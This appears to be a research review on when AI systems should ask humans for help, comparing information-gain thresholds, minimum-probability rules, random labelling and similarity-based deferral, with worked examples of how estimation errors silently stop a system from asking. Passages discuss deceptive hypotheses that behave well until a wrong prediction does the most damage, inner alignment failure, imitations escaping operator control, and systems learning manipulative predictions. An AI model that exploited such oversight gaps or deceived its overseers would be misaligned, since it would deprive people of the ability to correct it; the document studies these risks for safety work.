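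This gain is never negative, and it is zero if no answer would change the plan. The robot asks the question whose expected gain exceeds its cost by the most, or asks nothing if no question is worth its cost. In a simulated world of nine cells, asking about the effect of one well-chosen action improved the expected reward by 0.715, compared with 0.382 for a random question. The best fixed question, chosen with hindsight, gave 0.740.

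The rule is myopic because it assumes that the robot can ask only one question and will learn nothing afterwards. The robot can therefore ask too soon. In the same world, a robot that waited until the answer could affect its next move improved its reward by 0.869.

Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011), tested this rule against one that asked about the situations where the robot was least certain what the operator would do. This measure of uncertainty is not EIG, but it also ignores stakes. In a simulated grid of 441 cells where near-term rewards mattered most, the uncertainty rule did worse than the other rule and about as well as random questions, because it often asked about decisions that lay far in the future. With one intermediate weighting of future rewards, however, the uncertainty rule was ahead after the fourth and fifth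 questions.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses a threshold like HSIFAUH's but applies it to value. It describes a robot that must push a cup to a place known only to its user. The robot keeps a belief distribution over possible goals. At each step it considers pairs of actions and estimates how much better it could act if it knew which of the two the user prefers. If the largest estimated improvement exceeds the threshold, the robot asks about that pair. In a driving simulation, this method earned higher scores with fewer questions than a system that asked whenever the value of its best action was uncertain. Myers and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by trying values until the robot asks about as often as its designers want, rather than by estimating what the user's time is worth.

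Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) prove in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that when people can answer only a fixed share of cases, the best possible rule is to ask wherever human input is expected to reduce the system's loss by more than a threshold. The threshold is set so that the questions use up that share. The proof takes the system's predictions with and without human input as given, and it assumes that the system knows the expected loss of each.

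EIG can still be useful for choosing what to ask. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, separate that choice from the decision to ask at all. In their version of the game Battleship, a player can either fire at a square or ask a partner a yes-or-no question. Their system finds the candidate question with the highest EIG, but asks it only if the expected chance of a hit on the next turn, discounted for the delay, is higher than the chance of a hit now.

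Suppose the best shot has a 40% chance of hitting, and a question is equally likely to get a yes, which would raise that chance to 80%, or a no, which would raise it to 50%. The average after asking is 65%, which is still above 40% after a small discount, so the system asks. But if one square certainly contains a ship, no answer can improve on 100%, so the system fires even if a question about another ship would yield a full bit of information. Combined with better ways of picking questions and shots, this rule raised the win rate of Llama-4-Scout, a fairly weak language model, from 8% to 82% against human players.

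Value of information requires someone to put a number on each possible outcome, and it depends on the learner's hypotheses as much as expected information gain does. The value of asking about the fraudster's £50 invoice is also zero, because under the payment system's hypotheses neither answer would change what it should do.

### Knowledge that the task doesn't need

A simpler change to EIG takes account of what the knowledge is for without assigning a cost to every mistake. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, measure what an answer would reveal about the learner's future predictions instead of about its hypotheses. They call this expected predictive information gain (EPIG):

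$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\Big[H(y_*\mid x_*) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(y_*\mid x_*, x, y)\big]\Big].$$

Here $x_*$ is a case drawn at random from the task the learner will face, and $y_*$ is its answer. EPIG is how much the answer to $x$ is expected to reduce the predictive entropy of $y_*$.

Suppose a learner will have to predict coin A 95% of the time and an unrelated coin B 5% of the time. It is 90% confident about the bias of A and evenly split about the bias of B. Tossing B has the higher EIG, at 0.53 bits compared with 0.21 for A. Seeing one toss of a coin reduces the uncertainty about its next toss by 0.32 bits for B and 0.09 bits for A. Weighting these reductions by how often the learner must predict each coin gives an EPIG of 0.016 bits for B and 0.086 for A, so EPIG favours tossing A by a factor of five.

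Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how far the total information a learner gains can exceed the information it gains about the predictions it needs to make. Suppose a learner needs to predict a curve only between 0 and 1. If it takes more and more measurements, at points further and further from that range, the total information they give about the curve can grow without limit, while the information they give about the part between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

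Large pools of data make the problem worse because they contain more oddities, which tend to have high EIG. In a simulation with 100,000 unlabelled items, choosing by BALD gave much lower accuracy than choosing at random, while EPIG performed well. EPIG had its clearest lead over BALD in a test where a network had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. It also did well when the researchers drew the target cases from the pool itself, so it doesn't always need a separate sample of target cases.

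EPIG weights cases by how often they occur, so a question that matters only in rare emergencies scores close to zero. This is a drawback for deferral, though not for active learning. A designer could add extra emergencies to the target cases, but would still have to judge the stakes to decide how many.

### When the labeller is wrong

All these rules use human answers to reduce uncertainty, and human answers can be wrong. If a learner's hypotheses describe what the labeller will say, an exact calculation measures only uncertainty about the labeller's answers. Suppose a code reviewer always approves programs with a certain kind of security flaw. Once the learner can predict the approval, the EIG of asking is zero, and the learner approves such programs too. Asking the same reviewer more questions would only make the learner more certain.

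A designer may intend a system to treat every human answer as correct. The robot in the 2010 study does this even when its own experience contradicts the operator, because its goal is to perform well according to the operator's view of the world. The 2011 study instead includes a setting for how noisy or inconsistent the operator's answers are.

Allowing for random mistakes lowers the EIG. In the Battleship study, people answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. If each answer has an independent 7.5% chance of being wrong, a yes-or-no question can yield at most 0.62 bits instead of 1. Repeating the question then helps, because independent mistakes tend to average out.

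Repeating a question can mislead the learner when the labeller's mistakes aren't independent. Suppose the labeller misunderstands a question and gives the same wrong answer three times, while the learner still assumes independent errors. Each answer multiplies the odds of the false hypothesis by 0.925/0.075, or about 12. Starting from even odds, the learner ends up 99.95% confident in the false hypothesis.

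Disagreement between labellers causes a different problem. If 60% of people would choose action A and 40% would choose B, a learner that doesn't know who is answering will settle on a 60–40 split, treat the remaining uncertainty as aleatoric, and stop asking. A system that imitates people by sampling from this split would take action B 40% of the time, whether B is a harmless preference or a common mistake. In the 2019 discussion, Cohen suggested marking each household's data with an identifier so that the designer could choose whom to imitate, but the designer would still have to decide whose judgement to trust.

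A system can account for a labeller's mistakes if it models the labeller's answer separately from the truth. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) train one model to predict the truth, another to predict the human's answer, and a third to predict the truth once the human has answered. The system consults the human only if it expects the answer to improve the final decision by more than the penalty for asking.

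Suppose a system thinks that a tissue sample has a 15% chance of being cancerous, and a pathologist is right 80% of the time whether or not cancer is present. The EIG about the truth is 0.15 bits, so a system with a threshold of 0.1 bits would ask. But if a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad, the answer has no value, because the system would call the sample healthy even after a report of cancer, which raises the probability of cancer only to 41%. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system acting alone would report cancer. An answer of "healthy" would then change its decision, and asking would reduce the expected harm by the equivalent of 0.38 false alarms per sample.

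Pugnana and colleagues add that letting the human decide can waste the system's information. In their example, two yes-or-no facts determine which of four labels is correct. The system has access to only one fact, and the human only to the other. Each can guess the label correctly half the time, so no rule for choosing between them can do better than 50%. If the human instead reports their fact and the system combines it with its own, every prediction is right.

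To separate the truth from what people say, a model needs a better source of truth to train on. Wilder and colleagues had one for both of their tasks. For pictures of galaxies, they compared single volunteers with the consensus of more than 30. For tissue samples, they compared pathologists working under time pressure with an expert who had unlimited time. No such source exists for many of the judgements that people might want an AI system to imitate.

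## Can an approximation error make the system unsafe, or only less efficient?

An approximation error can make a system unsafe if it makes the estimated EIG too low, because the system then acts alone when an exact calculation would have made it ask a human. Cohen thought approximation would only reduce efficiency, because the design uses EIG only to set the probability of deferring to humans. Cohen argued that if that probability has a sound theoretical basis, approximating it won't make the system unsafe.

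In HSIFAUH, EIG determines whether the human or the system chooses the next action. It doesn't affect what the system does when it acts alone, so the system still imitates people even if the EIG estimate is very poor. An agent that pursues a reward is more exposed to approximation errors, because an error in its estimate of the reward changes what it tries to achieve.

But deferral also protects people from a bad imitation. HSIFAUH's guarantee covers unaided actions only when the true EIG is below the threshold, and an estimate below the threshold doesn't ensure that the true EIG is too.

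### Estimates that are too high or too low

An estimate that is too high can make the system ask for labels it doesn't need. HSIFAUH can make only a limited number of queries because each one uses up more than ε of a finite amount of uncertainty. If the estimate can exceed the true EIG by up to γ, each query is certain to use up only ε − γ, so the limit rises from $H(w_0)/\varepsilon$ to $H(w_0)/(\varepsilon-\gamma)$. In the job with twelve kinds of situation and a threshold of 0.01 nats, an overestimate of 0.005 nats would raise the limit from 1,318 queries to about 2,637. If γ is as large as ε, there is no limit, and the system may keep asking about things it has already learned. The guarantee on unaided actions still holds, because the true EIG is below the threshold whenever the estimate is.

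An estimate that is too low weakens that guarantee. Suppose the estimate can fall short of the true EIG by up to δ. The system acts alone when the estimate is below ε, so all one can say about the true EIG is that it is below ε + δ. Dividing by the belief in the true policy, as before, gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\bar p) \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon+\delta}{w(\theta^*)}.$$

If the estimate is instead always at least a fraction $c$ of the true EIG, the limit is $\varepsilon/(c\,w(\theta^*))$. An estimator that returns only a tenth of the true EIG therefore makes the limit ten times as large.

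The table shows how such errors weaken the guarantee in an earlier example, where the threshold is 0.001 nats and the belief in the true policy is 0.01.

| Error in the estimate | Limit on the divergence (nats) | Largest gap in any action's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 22 points |
| Detects a tenth of the true EIG | 1.0 | 71 points |
| Too low by up to 0.01 nats | 1.1 | 74 points |
| Too low by up to 0.045 nats | 4.6 | No useful limit |

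In the last row, the limit has reached $\ln(1/0.01)$, the ceiling that applies to the mixture whatever the threshold.

A designer who knows the factor $c$ can compensate by lowering the threshold. In the second row, dividing the threshold by ten restores the original guarantee but raises the limit on queries tenfold. A fixed shortfall is harder to correct. With δ = 0.01 nats, even a threshold of almost zero leaves a limit of 1 nat.

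The bound also assumes that the system draws its unaided actions from the exact Bayes mixture, but in practice it draws them from its neural networks. If a small ensemble contains nothing close to the true policy, its divergence from that policy has no upper bound, because it may give zero probability to the action a human would take. Cohen's claim is only about approximating the probability of deferring. But when the same networks supply both the estimate and the action, the missing policy can cause the system to choose a wrong action and also fail to detect that it should ask.

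### Which way the estimators err

Whether Cohen's claim holds in practice depends on which of these errors is more common. The methods from earlier sections divide as follows.

| Method | Usual error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nested Monte Carlo | Too high | Noise in the estimated mixture |
| Trained approximation to the mixture | Too high | Misfit adds to the estimate |
| Prior contrastive estimation | Too low | It is a lower bound |
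| Trained network from answers to hypotheses | Too low | Its errors lose information |
| BALD with few networks | Too low | Noise lowers the predictive entropy |
| Ensemble that shares a pretrained model | Too low | The members share errors |
| Dropout at a fixed rate | Either | Its spread hardly responds to more data |

Methods that err on the side of caution need samples from the learner's true beliefs, so the methods engineers use with large networks mostly err toward too little caution.

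The way a learner approximates its beliefs can add to the problem. Variational inference, a common method, searches a manageable family of distributions for the one that minimizes the KL divergence from the approximation to the exact beliefs. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) explain in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that minimizing the divergence in this direction fits the dominant peak of the beliefs, while minimizing it in the opposite direction spreads the approximation out to cover every possibility.

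The first order barely penalizes omitting an unlikely hypothesis. If an approximation drops a hypothesis with a 1% share of belief and rescales the rest, its divergence from the true beliefs is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats. In the opposite order, the divergence is infinite. An approximation can therefore have almost no divergence in the first order and still omit the one hypothesis that would have made the system ask.

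Cohen recommended HSIFAUH's rule partly because it would make the system defer in novel circumstances, unless it was fairly sure that it wouldn't learn much. This requires its estimate of the information gain to be high when it meets something new, but uncertainty estimates tend to be least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

### A hypothesis that ten networks miss

Suppose a payment system meets a certain kind of request. Hypotheses with 99% of its belief predict that the human would pay, and one with the remaining 1% predicts that the human would hold the payment for a check. Each prediction is certain. The EIG of asking is

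$$-0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln 0.01 \approx 0.056 \text{ nats}.$$

With a threshold of 0.01 nats, a system that calculates this exactly will ask.

Now suppose the system estimates EIG from ten networks drawn independently from its beliefs. The probability that all ten miss the unlikely hypothesis is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. When that happens, the networks agree, so the estimate is zero and the system pays without asking. It would need about 300 networks to have a 95% chance of including the unlikely hypothesis.

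The average error greatly understates this problem. If one of the ten networks represents the unlikely hypothesis, the estimate is 0.33 nats, nearly six times the true value. Averaged over many sets of ten networks, the estimate is 0.032 nats, a little over half the true EIG and three times the threshold. An engineer who checked only that average might conclude that the system would ask, even though it would fail to ask nine times out of ten.

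If the unlikely hypothesis is true, the consequences depend on whether the system draws new networks for each request. Suppose it receives this kind of request 1,000 times, and one answer from the human would teach it the right action.

| How the system estimates EIG | Expected number of wrong payments |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0 |
| Ten new networks for each request | 9 |
| The same ten networks throughout | 904 |

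If the system draws new samples at every request, a hypothesis missing from one draw may appear in a later one, so the system usually asks before long. A fixed ensemble that omits the hypothesis will keep omitting it unless someone retrains it, and even retraining won't help if the omission comes from a pretrained model that all the networks share.

With the same numbers, the error can make the system more efficient but less safe. If there are 1,000 kinds of request, each with its own 1% hypothesis, and those hypotheses are true 1% of the time, the exact system asks about every kind once and makes no mistakes. The system with fixed ensembles asks about only 96 kinds. It saves some 904 questions but gets about nine kinds of request permanently wrong. The second system would look better to someone who tracked only the cost of labelling.

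### Errors that prevent their own correction

A learner normally recovers from mistakes by seeing more data. Underestimating EIG can prevent this, because the system gets a label only if it asks. When it pays a request without asking, it learns nothing about whether a human would have paid. Its belief in the unlikely hypothesis stays at 1%, so it treats the next request the same way.

The closest formal results concern the multi-armed bandit, a related problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees the reward of the one it chose. Phan and colleagues studied how Thompson sampling behaves when the learner draws its hypotheses from an approximation to its beliefs instead of the beliefs themselves.

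In their example, one arm gives an average reward of 0.6 and the other 0.5, but the learner initially expects 0.1 from the first and 0.9 from the second. They compared exact Thompson sampling with two approximations, one with a standard deviation 4.5 times that of the exact beliefs and the other 0.3 times. Over 100 rounds, both approximations collected less reward than the exact method. With the wide approximation, the learner tried the worse arm too often but still came to favour the better one. With the narrow approximation, it mostly kept choosing the worse arm, so it never gathered enough evidence to tell which was better.

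They also prove that this can continue forever when there are two arms and rewards from the worse arm reveal nothing about whether the other is better. An approximation can then make the learner always choose the worse arm while staying close to the learner's true beliefs, because the learner never gets evidence about which arm is better. The learner loses a constant amount per round on average, however long it runs. A very small approximation error can have this effect only if the prior very strongly favours the worse arm.

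Deferral fits the theorem's condition well because when the system acts without asking, it learns nothing about what the human would have done. The system in the payment example falls into the same trap, and asking is the arm it neglects.

*Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) extends this result. It proves that a learner can still suffer such constant losses when the KL divergence is small in only one order, but can avoid them if the error is bounded in both orders. It also notes that these are worst cases, and that approximate methods need not fail on average.

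A deployed system may still recover through labels from other situations. If the human holds a similar payment elsewhere, the networks may generalize from that answer, and their predictions for this payment may start to differ. How often this happens depends on how the networks generalize, which HSIFAUH's guarantee doesn't cover.

The trap is also less severe for a system that defers with a probability instead of a threshold, which may explain Cohen's confidence. Cohen described EIG as setting "the probability of deferring", although HSIFAUH as Cohen defined it has a threshold. BoMAI asks with a probability proportional to EIG, so if its estimate is a tenth of the true value, the mentor steps in about a tenth as often. The agent still learns, but more slowly. The argument that EIG tends to zero still holds as long as the estimate stays within fixed factors above and below the true EIG. In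 the long run, the error then only makes the agent less efficient, as Cohen said, though the agent acts unaided more often in the meantime. An estimate of exactly zero breaks this argument too, because the probability of asking is then zero whatever constant multiplies the estimate.

### Is a wrong imitation dangerous?

Even if the system acts too soon, the result may be no worse than a clumsy imitation of a person. Cohen defended this view elsewhere in the 2019 discussion. Dai had argued that an imitation must model human values accurately to be safe, while a reinforcement learning agent could be dangerous with only a rough model of people. Cohen gave four reasons why moderate errors about values would not be particularly dangerous:

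- An imitation that knew how its values differed from people's would have to contain a more accurate model of people. That model would be simpler on its own, so learning would favour it.
- Complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error in a model of a human, so small or moderate errors shouldn't end the world.
- The operators could reward and punish the imitations, and a contented imitation would have to be very unlike a person to organize a rebellion.
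- Imitations of humans would pursue goals as humans do, lazily and with common sense.

Dai was not persuaded that the operators could stay in control. Cohen had speculated about running as many as seven billion imitations to monitor the world, and Dai asked why so many copies with inhuman values would not be a potential catastrophe. Cohen compared controlling them to maintaining power over a large population, which people have managed before. Dai replied that no known way of doing this is very robust, and that so much power might corrupt the people in charge. Dai also shared a worry that even perfect imitations might be unsafe in extreme circumstances, because humans might be.

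Earlier that year, the AI researcher David Krueger had raised a different concern in the post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). He points out that human decisions come from planning, so a good imitator will probably learn to plan. If it learns the planning slightly wrong, it may end up pursuing goals that people don't share. For example, a human may plan only a limited time ahead, while the imitator learns to plan with no time limit. But Krueger concedes that such mistakes "may be relatively harmless", and he is very uncertain about how much the problem matters.

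In the discussion with Cohen, Krueger said the concern was superhuman planning, which might be simpler to learn than planning with human limits. Cohen replied that a Bayesian learner would quickly discard the hypothesis that people are superhuman planners, since people don't take over the world. Krueger called this a very good argument, but was thinking of a learner closer to a neural network. Such a network might first learn to plan in general and only later learn the human limits on planning, and it would be dangerous in the meantime.

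Errors in the EIG estimate matter most in that period. If the networks learn the general idea at different times, they will disagree and the system will ask. If they all learn it at the same time, the estimate will be low when the imitation is worst.

Cohen and Hutter answer Krueger at greater length in their 2025 paper. They argue that a learner has to explain all its data, and that an explanation in which people act normally in most situations but plan optimally in a few would be cumbersome. They also argue that an advanced learner with a nearly correct explanation will probably find the correction, because learning favors the explanation that fits best. This reply is good where the learner has data that distinguish the explanations, but weaker where the system has never asked. Two explanations that differ only there fit the data equally well, so the learner must rely on its preference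 for simple ones.

Their main argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very poor imitation. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that there are no data on what a person would do with the power to dominate everyone else. The system ought to defer in that situation, but it will do so only if its estimate reflects the lack of data.

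Much of this disagreement depends on what "unsafe" means. Cohen's arguments are mainly about extinction and the loss of human control. They give some reason to think that an imitator that asks too rarely won't take over the world. But it could still pay a fraudster or delete a company's folder, because a slightly inaccurate imitation of an employee can make those mistakes.

### What Cohen said in 2021

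Cohen was later more cautious about approximation, in the comments on a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The post presented Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, which asks for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. The imitator doesn't use EIG, but it has the same weakness if the networks that stand in for the hypotheses all make the same mistakes.

One commenter on the post raised this possibility, and Cohen agreed that an ensemble of neural networks may have correlated errors. Cohen claimed only a theoretical solution, for idealized Bayesian reasoning. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thought that networks trained by the same process were likely to behave very similarly, and more so as they got larger.

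Cohen also considered a learner that saves computation by generating only some of the possible hypotheses. Cohen wrote that if it did this so badly that it overlooked plausible ones, this "could introduce an inner alignment failure", meaning the system might come to follow a hypothesis with goals of its own. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 claim, because overlooking plausible hypotheses is also how ten networks produce an EIG estimate of zero. Cohen added that such a learner would be noticeably less intelligent, and expected a good search to find any hypothesis a human could think of.

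The comments also considered hypotheses that make harmful predictions on purpose, predicting human actions correctly until a wrong prediction could do the most damage. Christiano pointed out that this is worth attempting only when the system might fail to notice its uncertainty and therefore not ask. If such hypotheses exist, underestimates are more dangerous than their average frequency suggests, because the harmful predictions will coincide with them. Cohen and Hutter consider such hypotheses implausible. They argue, for instance, that a planner hidden inside a network would not make its imitation more accurate during training, so training would tend to gradually remove it.

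Overestimates may also cause harm. In the same comments, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, sketched a proof that assumes asking can't turn safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour, but she noted that one should question this assumption. Christiano asked whether it is always safe to wait, or whether many well-behaved systems might all stop at once. For example, it is dangerous for a self-driving car to stop on a motorway to ask its owner a question, even if the answer would be informative.

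### Labelling pipelines and deployed systems

Cohen's claim is most convincing for a labelling pipeline, where a learner chooses which items people should label and nothing acts on its predictions in the meantime. A missed query leaves a gap in the training data, which engineers can look for before release by labelling a separate random sample. If the gap affects 1% of cases, 300 random cases have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the engineers find the gap, they have lost some time and labels. If nobody checks, the gap becomes a fault in the released system.

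A deployed system acts as soon as it decides not to ask. If it handles 1,000 cases a day and has the same gap, it makes about ten mistakes on the first day, before anyone has had a chance to test for them. A mistake can also affect later cases. Cohen and colleagues observe in the abstract of their 2022 paper that one mistake during learning can lead to completely different events, unless the environment restarts. For example, a fraudster whose invoice is paid may send more, so the system faces cases it would never have met if it had asked about the first.

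In 2019, Cohen also mentioned a version of the imitator that learns first and starts work only once its belief entropy is low enough. In that version, the approximation affects only the decision of when to stop learning. If it underestimated the remaining uncertainty, the system would start work too early, and no human would step in after that.

In a deployed system that asks a human whenever its estimate of the expected information gain (EIG) exceeds a threshold, approximation errors make the system less efficient but not unsafe if the estimate is never too low and waiting for an answer is safe. The same is true if the estimate is never below a known fraction of the true EIG and the designer has lowered the threshold to match. It is nearly true if the errors are independent from one occasion to the next and people can reverse the few mistakes the system makes before it asks. Fixed ensembles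 of fine-tuned networks don't normally meet any of these conditions, because their errors persist and their estimates can be zero when the true EIG is not.

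## Which rules for asking keep a guarantee when the estimate is poor?

A system that asks only when its EIG estimate is high has no protection if the estimate is wrongly low. Other rules for asking don't need an EIG estimate, though each has its own assumptions.

| Rule | When the system asks | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule | When leading hypotheses disagree about an action | No unaided action is likelier than under the human's policy | The human's policy stays among the leading hypotheses | Rate falls to zero, but the proven limit is enormous |
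| Random labelling | At a fixed rate, whatever the case | Labelled cases are representative of the rest | The system can't predict which cases people will label | A fixed share, forever |
| Similarity | When no answered case is close enough | Almost as little risk of catastrophe as with the mentor, in the long run | Similar cases call for similar actions, and the system can measure similarity | Rate falls to zero, very slowly if cases have many features |
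| Calibrated threshold | When more than one option passes a tested cut-off | A chosen success rate, on average | New cases resemble the calibration cases | More if the network's confidence is poor |

### The lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it, and asks the human with the remaining probability. A hypothesis is leading if its probability is at least a small constant α times the combined probability of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it.

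Cohen and colleagues test this on a simulated travel agency with three fussy clients. When a client wants a restaurant, an employee makes four yes-or-no choices: vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. For each client and each feature, the employee says yes with a probability of one third, two thirds or one. With 12 pairs of client and feature, that makes 3<sup>12</sup> = 531,441 hypotheses about the employee.

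After 1,000 steps of one run, the imitator is almost certain about the second client, who always wants a star and a photogenic setting. Only four replies are then likely. The table compares each reply's probability under the favoured hypothesis with its lowest probability under any of the leading hypotheses. These probabilities are calculated from the beliefs the paper reports for that step.

| Vegetarian options | Local specialities | Favoured hypothesis | Lowest leading hypothesis |
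|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Yes | Yes | 22.2% | 7.4% |
| No | No | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| No | Yes | 11.1% | 7.4% |
| Total | | 100% | 37.0% |

The imitator therefore asks 63% of the time, although the most likely rival hypothesis about this client has a probability of four in a million. The EIG of asking is about a millionth of a nat, so HSIFAUH with a threshold of 0.001 nats would already be acting without asking.

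This caution protects against actions the human would avoid. As long as the true policy is among the leading hypotheses, the lowest probability they assign to an action can't exceed the true one. If the human would take a dangerous action once in a million times, the imitator takes it unaided at most that often. The human may also take it when asked, so the total probability is at most two in a million, or zero if the human would never take it.

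The chance that the true policy ever drops out of the leading group is at most $\alpha/w_0(\theta^*)$, where $w_0(\theta^*)$ is the policy's prior probability. Setting $\alpha$ to a thousandth of that prior limits the chance to at most 0.1%.

A third result limits the queries. Writing $q_t$ for the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal A|$ for the number of actions,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t q_t^3\Big] \;\le\; \frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w_0(\theta^*)}+12\Big).$$

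If the sum of cubes is finite, queries become rare but need not end. For example, an imitator that asked with probability $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$ would make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps and would never stop asking.

The paper's last theorem covers whole sequences of events. If an event would be unlikely enough with the human in charge throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator, provided the human and the environment respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The theorem's bound on the event's probability with the imitator is weak, because small increases in risk can compound over many steps. With two actions, a prior of 0.1 for the true policy, α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the bound is below 100% only for events whose probability under the human is less than about 10<sup>−34,600</sup>. In practice it is useful for events the human would never cause, for which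 the bound is zero.

The simulation went much better than these limits suggest. With a uniform prior, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes would be about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>. A client quit if the recommendations fitted some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator made 487 queries on average (± 53) and no client quit. Clients made requests in about three eighths of the steps, so the employee handled about 4% of the requests.

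The test satisfied the main assumption, since the employee's true policy was one of the 531,441 hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues concede that including the true policy will often be infeasible for real people. They also can't offer general advice on setting α, which should be a few orders of magnitude below the prior probability of the true policy, which is unknown. If that probability is ten times smaller and the designer lowers α to match, the limit on queries grows about 10,000-fold. They suggest starting with a run of demonstrations, which usually raises the probability of the true policy before the imitator begins to act.

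### What a neural version would need

A neural version could take the lowest probability that any network in an ensemble gives an action. If 999 networks were certain of one action and one was certain of another, the estimated EIG would be very low, but this rule would make the system ask every time.

The minimum rule can't recover a hypothesis that every network misses. Adding networks makes such a miss less likely, but their errors also lower the minimum, which leads to needless questions. Suppose ten networks estimate a choice that is truly 50–50, each with a typical error of 5 percentage points. The lowest estimate for each of the two actions averages about 42%, so the system asks the remaining 15% of the time, even though it has nothing to learn. With 100 such networks, it asks 25% of the time. A designer would need some way to exclude networks that fit the data badly, as α does for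 exact beliefs.

Text poses another difficulty, because a system can't list every possible response and find the lowest probability of each. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that avoids the list:

1. Draw a response from the average of $k$ models.
2. Average the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give to this response, and divide by the average of all $k$.
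3. Accept the response with that probability, or try again.
4. Abstain after $R$ failed attempts.

With $s = 1$ and $R = 1$, the chance of producing a response is exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it. This is the minimum rule, except that the system abstains instead of asking. But small disagreements multiply in long responses. If the lowest probability is 5% below the average at each of 100 word pieces, the system accepts the response only 0.6% of the time. More attempts would reduce abstention but give an unsafe response more chances to be accepted.

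The minimum rule may also be useful for systems that do more than imitate. Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning and limit its KL divergence from a trusted policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this limit becomes unreliable for an advanced agent if the trusted policy is itself a Bayesian prediction of what someone would do. They also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem plausibly matters in practice. Their theoretical alternative is the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

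### Letting chance decide

A designer can avoid relying on the network's uncertainty by choosing at random which cases people label. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes making that choice after the system has decided what to do. If the system can't predict the choice, good behaviour on the labelled cases should carry over to the rest.

If 3,000 randomly chosen cases contain no failures, a designer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This guarantee holds for any network, even one with very poor uncertainty estimates. Christiano thinks strict random sampling is usually more than people need, but he values it as a solution that takes relatively few resources and should still work in extreme cases.

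The guarantee covers the rate of failure and not the worst failure. If people label 1% of cases, they will probably miss a failure that happens only a few times:

| Times the failure occurs | Chance that people label none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

A single disaster in a million cases barely changes the average, and people would miss it 99% of the time. Random labelling therefore suits frequent mistakes that people can reverse much better than rare disasters.

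Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists further gaps. A system that never stops learning can eventually adapt when its cases change, but it may perform very badly in the meantime. The labels must also be independent of the system's output. One commenter pointed out that this is hard to arrange when several systems predict the same thing. Suppose the systems predict share prices, and each system's developers hide its prediction on random days and train it on the price that follows. The other systems' predictions are still public on those days and can move the price, so the systems may learn to make manipulative predictions together.

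In the 2019 discussion, Dai was unsure of the pros and cons of selecting cases at random and by EIG. The earlier payment example, in which the human would hold 1,000 requests for a check, gives one comparison of the two.

| Rule | Expected number of wrong payments |
|---|---|
| Exact EIG | 0 |
| EIG estimated by the same ten networks throughout | 904 |
| Random labelling of 1% of requests | 99 |
| Ten networks and random labelling | 90 |

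Asking based on an accurate EIG estimate works much better here than asking at random, because the system asks before its first mistake. But asking at random works much better than relying on a fixed ensemble that lacks the relevant hypothesis. Adding random queries to the EIG rule means at most about ten extra queries per 1,000 requests. Without them, a system might never ask, and so never learn that it should.

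*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) supports a mixture for a related problem, in which researchers use a model's uncertainty to decide which survey answers or other data to collect. If the uncertainty estimates are poor, the results can be noisier than those from uniform random sampling. The paper's method mixes the two kinds of sampling according to the quality of the uncertainty scores, and its estimates are never worse than those from uniform sampling. This guarantee is about statistical accuracy and doesn't show that a system's unaided actions are safe.

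The drawback of querying a random share of cases is that the queries never end. At a rate of 1%, a system that handles a million cases a year would need 10,000 random labels every year, even after it had nothing left to learn.

### Asking about the unfamiliar

A system can also ask when a case is unlike any that a human has already answered. A related early idea is "knows what it knows" learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008. Their learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know", which it may do only a limited number of times. If there are finitely many hypotheses and each predicts with certainty, the learner can ask whenever the remaining ones disagree. Each reply rules out at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks fewer times than there are hypotheses.

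*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) bases the decision to ask on distance between cases rather than agreement between hypotheses. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over its lifetime. The agent never observes these probabilities and can learn only by asking a mentor what to do.

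Their main assumption, local generalization, is that an action the mentor chose in one case is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar case. Writing $\mu(x,a)$ for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in case $x$, and $\pi^m(x)$ for the mentor's action,

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

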